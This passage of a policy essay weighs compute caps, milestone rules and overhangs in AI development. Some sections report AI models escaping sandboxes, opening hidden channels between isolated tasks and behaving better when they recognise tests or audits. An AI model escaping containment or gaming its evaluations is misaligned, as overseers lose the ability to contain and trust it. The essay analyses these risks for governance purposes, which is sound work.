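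OpenAI had to apply the rule to GPT-6 Astra in August 2026. After preliminary tests, it said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, at which a model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

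OpenAI therefore treated doubt about the model's capability as enough to trigger the rule. This is sensible because a false alarm only causes delay. It would be reckless to lift a restriction by the same standard, since "we cannot rule out that the safeguards are adequate" is true of almost any safeguards. A milestone rule can work with a rough capability test if it errs on the side of caution, but it needs strong evidence that the safeguards are adequate, and safeguards are harder to measure well than capability.

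| Rule or decision | What triggers it | What allows the company to continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | A model may have reached the Critical level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic's delay | Preparation for the next large pretraining run | At least six weeks and "a higher standard of alignment and security" |
| OpenAI's September pause | An agent reached the internet from its sandbox | Stronger containment |
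| Pachocki's proposal | A set pretraining loss | Good enough understanding and monitoring of AI behaviour |

Containment comes closest to a definite milestone. Before resuming training, OpenAI built an offline environment and had its strongest models try to break out. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. A regulator could base a rule on such a test, for example by requiring that no model escape in 3,000 attempts.

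Passing would still leave considerable uncertainty. If 3,000 independent attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the chance of escape per attempt is below 0.1%. A company that ran a million similar sessions could still have up to 1,000 escapes. The test would also use today's models as attackers, while the containment has to hold the next model. And no equally clear test exists for whether a model would try to escape in the first place.

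If governments adopted milestones together, Carlsmith expects that an international body would find it hard to judge safety and approve further development unless the countries shared algorithms and other secrets, which they may refuse to do. They could agree to halt first and work out the approvals later. But if some countries or companies could not be held to the halt for long, the others would soon have to decide whether their own next step was safe enough.

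## Does limiting one quantity push growth into the others?

A company that can't spend its next million dollars on a larger training run will spend it on the next cheapest source of capability, such as reinforcement learning, better data or more inference compute. Economists call this substitution. How much growth it restores depends on how good the alternatives are, which varies with the cap.

A ceiling on single training runs leaves developers other good ways to use their computing. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's December post, relays Kaplan's view that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even with no limit on the speed of its research. It would spend its computing on experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning instead. Kaplan still calls computing perhaps the most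 important resource in AI research, so a company that lost its chips altogether would find it much harder to compensate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* goes further and assumes that better algorithms come only from experiments that use computing. In its model, progress in algorithms therefore slows whenever growth in compute does. The paper concedes that this assumption is contestable.

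Companies have already substituted reinforcement learning for pretraining once, without any rule forcing them to. According to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, developers made little progress in scaling up pretraining after GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scaled it up by another factor of ten, but OpenAI soon retired the model. Developers turned to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5. This shows that the switch can be quick and productive, but not how companies would respond to a cap, because reinforcement learning had just begun to work well and they might have moved to it even if pretraining had kept scaling.

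### Is reinforcement learning the riskier path?

Kaplan expects companies under a limit on pretraining loss to build smaller, cheaper pretrained models and use much more reinforcement learning on them. They might also move next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

To show why this could be dangerous, Kaplan published results for four Claude models that were post-trained together. An automated audit scored each one for misaligned behaviour, with lower scores being better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 at 3.10, Opus 5.5 at 2.79 and Fable 5.2 at 2.67. Kaplan interprets the results to mean that a stronger pretrained model generalises better from alignment training. Intense reinforcement learning, by contrast, magnifies any mistake in how an environment gives out rewards and can teach a model to chase scores.

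The four scores support only part of this argument. The models differ in the strength of their pretraining, so the scores suggest that a weak pretrained model is harder to align. They don't show what would happen if a company gave the same weak model twice as much reinforcement learning. The best and worst scores also differ by only 16%.

机器之心 reports that Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary and notes that Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 cheated much less when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, so some of its good audit score may come from recognising the audit.

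Researchers have only begun to measure such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to calculate which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the discussion had mostly relied on qualitative arguments until then.

OpenAI wants to limit pretraining partly because, as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for monitors to read. Kaplan accepts this and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did. But Kaplan argues that the models doing the monitoring also improve with pretraining, and that restricting pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted is the greater risk. There is too little published evidence to tell which danger is larger. A cap on research compute would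 avoid the choice because it counts both kinds of training.

### Three kinds of stored progress

A company can also wait for a limit to end. Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that companies could use the time under a pretraining limit to find better training methods, then apply them when the limit ended. People who study pacing call this stored progress an overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says an overhang exists to the extent that leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to.

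Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates an overhang. Under a loss limit, companies build up algorithms they have discovered but can't use in a frontier model. Under a cap on research compute, they build up computing power, since chips that serve customers can go back to research. Under a deployment lag, they build up models that are better than the ones their researchers may use.

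Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency triples each year and its stock of chips quadruples, so that without a cap the effective compute of its best model grows twelvefold a year. Set today's effective compute at 1. A law now holds the company's pretrained models at their present loss for a year, while its algorithmic efficiency and chip stock keep growing at the same rates. After that year, its best pretrained model still has an effective compute of 1, but if the law ends, the company can train one with 3 × 4 = 12.

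Suppose the law instead cuts research compute from 64% of the company's computing to 15%. By the square-root rule, research runs at 48% of its usual speed, so efficiency rises 1.7-fold over the year (3^0.48). The company now has four times as many chips, so 15% of its computing is slightly less than 64% was at the start, and effective compute reaches only about 1.6 times its starting level. When the cap ends, the company can return the other chips to research and reach 6.8 times.

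With a nine-month lag, the company can train models of any size, but its researchers use older ones. If the lag slows their work by 41%, as it did when AI doubled research speed every year, efficiency rises 1.9-fold and effective compute rises 7.6-fold. Ending the lag immediately makes research 1.7 times as fast, but there are no unused chips or methods to release.

| Rule, in force for one year | What the company stores | Effective compute before the rule ends | Effective compute it can reach at once | Delay that remains |
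|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss held at today's level | Methods and chips | 1 | 12 | None |
| Research compute cut to 15% | Chips serving customers | 1.6 | 6.8 | 2.8 months |
| Nine-month lag | Models barred from research | 7.6 | 7.6 | 2.2 months |

The last column shows how long the company would normally take to increase its effective compute to 12 from the level it can reach. The rule that holds models back most completely leaves no delay once it ends, because it doesn't slow research or the supply of chips.

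For simplicity, these figures assume the lag applies in full from the first day, and they leave out post-training and the months it takes to train a new model. Larsen and colleagues expect a loss limit to store somewhat less progress than a cap on all capabilities, because a loss limit allows post-training.

### Sudden and gradual lifting

The first row of the table assumes that the regulator lifts the loss limit all at once. The regulator could instead let effective compute rise on a schedule, either at the usual twelvefold a year or at twice that speed (144-fold a year). The next table shows the month in which the company reaches each level of effective compute if the year-long hold begins in month 0.

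| Effective compute | No cap | Lifted at once | Lifted at twice the usual speed | Lifted at the usual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| 144 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 36 |
| 1,728 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 48 |

If the regulator lifts the limit all at once, the hold delays only the levels that the company would have reached during that year. A model with an effective compute of 2 comes about nine months late, but models with 12 or more come on time. If the regulator instead raises the limit gradually at the usual growth rate, every later level comes a full year late. At twice that rate, the delay shrinks from twelve months to zero over the second year.

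The delay and the overhang are two measures of the same gap. A twelvefold overhang is a year of growth that the company could have had but didn't, so a regulator can't release it without losing the year's delay. Raising the limit at the usual speed preserves the whole delay, but also the twelvefold overhang, for as long as the schedule lasts, so a company that breaks the rules in the third year would gain as much as one that broke them at the end of the first. Only a policy that also slows research or the supply of chips can produce a delay without an equally large overhang.

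### Does an overhang make a cap self-defeating?

Critics of caps can point to the second row of the table. If the cap is lifted suddenly, a model with an effective compute of 12 arrives in the same month as it would have without a cap. Society gets no extra time to prepare for it and loses the practice it would have gained from a year of testing the models in between.

The cap might even make the model arrive earlier. Developers have less reason to look for hard-to-find efficiency gains while compute is growing quickly, and a limit on compute would give them more reason to look. If efficiency improved fourfold during the hold instead of threefold, the company could jump to 16 and end up about six weeks ahead of where it would have been without the cap. It could then keep using the new methods with as much compute as it liked.

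Larsen and colleagues also warn that unused algorithms can leak or be stolen, which would speed up rivals while the company that discovered them stands still. Even without leaks or theft, rivals need less compute each year to reach a fixed frontier. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability, counting gains from post-training, fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At that rate, a developer could match a model like Grok 4, which took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with between 8 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that if software improves fast enough, then soon after frontier models can help novices make biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

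Defenders answer that a jump isn't inevitable. According to AI Impacts, restricting training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the policy ends suddenly or someone evades it, and progress can then largely catch up to where it would have been. Larsen and colleagues add that the limits might last or that regulators might lift them gradually. They also think even a temporary delay can be worth the overhang it creates.

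How much a hold helps depends on what people need the time for. Securing a data centre, passing a law or training auditors takes months, whatever models exist at the time, so a year's hold helps with all of these even if capability then jumps. But researchers who want to know how a more capable model might deceive its monitors need such a model to study. For them, a hold that is suddenly lifted is worse than no cap, because they get the model with an effective compute of 12 on the same date either way, but with the hold they never get to work with one at 4 or 8.

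The outcome also depends on how completely the company can catch up. If efficiency only doubles during the hold, because researchers lack newer models to help them, the company can reach 8 and two months of delay remain. If it also buys fewer chips, so that its stock doubles, it can reach 4 and just over five months remain. Catching up also takes practical work. A run twelve times larger than any the company has tried could fail in new ways, and OpenAI may have spent two years learning how to scale up pretraining, if gw is right. Chips that serve customers are also hard to take back quickly without breaking contracts.

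The critics' argument applies most strongly to voluntary limits among rival companies. The first company to leave such an agreement gains the whole overhang while the others still hold back, so each has a reason to leave first, and the agreement is likely to end suddenly. A law with a published schedule is less likely to end this way, although a new government could repeal it. The harm critics describe comes mainly from sudden endings, so their argument is more about how to end a cap than whether to have one.

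### What export controls did to Chinese developers

US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, in place since October 2022, are the closest thing to a real test of what developers do when they can't get more compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many Chinese developers "compute-poor". In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Having less compute also makes it harder for Chinese developers to run experiments.

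Some Chinese developers clearly worked hard on efficiency. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with the American rules. DeepSeek wrote its own software to make the most of those connections. It also refined mixture of experts, the technique that Gundlach and colleagues credited with a twofold gain in efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises that estimate to perhaps threefold for DeepSeek's version, after a commenter pointed out refinements it had left out.

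There is little sign that the chip shortage gave Chinese developers better methods than their American rivals. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much total compute as a Chinese rival. If its training runs are larger by the same ratio and the two developers' methods are equally good, the Chinese developer should be about six months behind at twelvefold annual growth. Parrack treats the American research lead as a few months, which is about the same or slightly less. This rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers kept up in efficiency, and perhaps did a little better, but did not fully make up for their shortage of chips.

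Export controls may not have achieved even that much by themselves. The AI Futures Project notes that Chinese companies distil American models and could steal American algorithms, so it expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China too. DeepSeek might also have done the same work without export controls, since every developer saves money by using chips more efficiently, but we can't observe what would have happened if China had had unlimited access to chips.

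Export controls also differ from most of the caps in this debate because they restrict a country's whole supply of chips, including those for experiments. They resemble a cap on research compute more than a ceiling on single runs. An American company under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would still have plenty of chips, money and researchers, and could test many more ideas than DeepSeek could. The Chinese case may therefore understate how much efficiency work such a ceiling would prompt. It is a better guide to a cap on all research compute, and it suggests that companies under that kind of cap would make up for only part of what they lost.

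### Limits on algorithmic research

If the problem is a build-up of unused algorithmic progress, a regulator could try to restrict the search for better algorithms. Larsen and colleagues would favour a loss limit much more if it also restricted this build-up. MIRI's draft agreement goes further and bans research into better training algorithms, although MIRI concedes that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

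Capping training compute may make such a ban less necessary. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest improvements save more compute in larger runs. As training compute grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, or about 3.5-fold a year. If every run had been fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year, and nearly all of that gain would have come from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer. MIRI's draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which would be too fast if training compute stopped growing.

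The same finding makes an overhang harder to see. During the year-long hold, the company might measure a 1.9-fold gain in small experiments. When the limit ended and the company applied the same methods on four times as many chips, some methods would save more compute than they had in the tests. The jump would then be larger than the 7.6-fold increase the company had expected.

A limit on algorithms would be less effective than its supporters hope if training runs keep growing. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for an international effort, would let the largest runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress. Forethought objects that larger runs make good methods easier to notice. If nobody had yet discovered the Transformer, even a badly built one would easily beat an LSTM at today's scale, so researchers could hardly miss it. Delay might also make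 a discovery more valuable, since a method that saves a factor of 3 in compute today could save a factor of 100 in larger future runs. The evidence for this comes mainly from pretraining. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends on scale in the same way, but finds no conclusive evidence.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect is real but small. Davidson guesses that companies compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, and compute grows much less in a few months than in eight years. If so, little of the progress they measure would depend on larger runs, and most would continue under a ceiling on training compute, which would strengthen the case for limiting research as well. Davidson asks companies to publish the data that would settle this.

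Without such data, a regulator could not enforce a rule that efficiency may improve by at most, for example, 50% a year. Researchers disagree about the gain from even one famous method, mixture of experts. Besides the estimates of twofold and threefold, Forethought cites one paper that finds a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another that finds a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP.

A rule that covered only algorithms would also leave out much of the progress. In experiments by Patel and Han, better data accounted for about two thirds of the efficiency gain, measured on a log scale. The share may be smaller at the frontier. Forethought cites a claim that filtering data helps when compute is scarce, but that a developer with enough compute does best without filtering.

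Auditors can't see ideas, but the log of computing jobs that Larsen and Dean propose would let them see most of the experiments used to search for better methods. In practice, a limit on algorithmic research would be a limit on research compute, perhaps with extra rules about which experiments a company may run. Lifland warns that the basic way around nearly any such rule is to do the prohibited work on unmonitored machines.

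Small experiments need few machines. In a week at full speed, the 16 H100 chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored could complete a thousand runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, the largest size that Patel and Han used. A hidden group could use those runs to find improvements that work at any scale, but it would probably miss methods that help only in very large runs. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, those methods produced most of the past gains.
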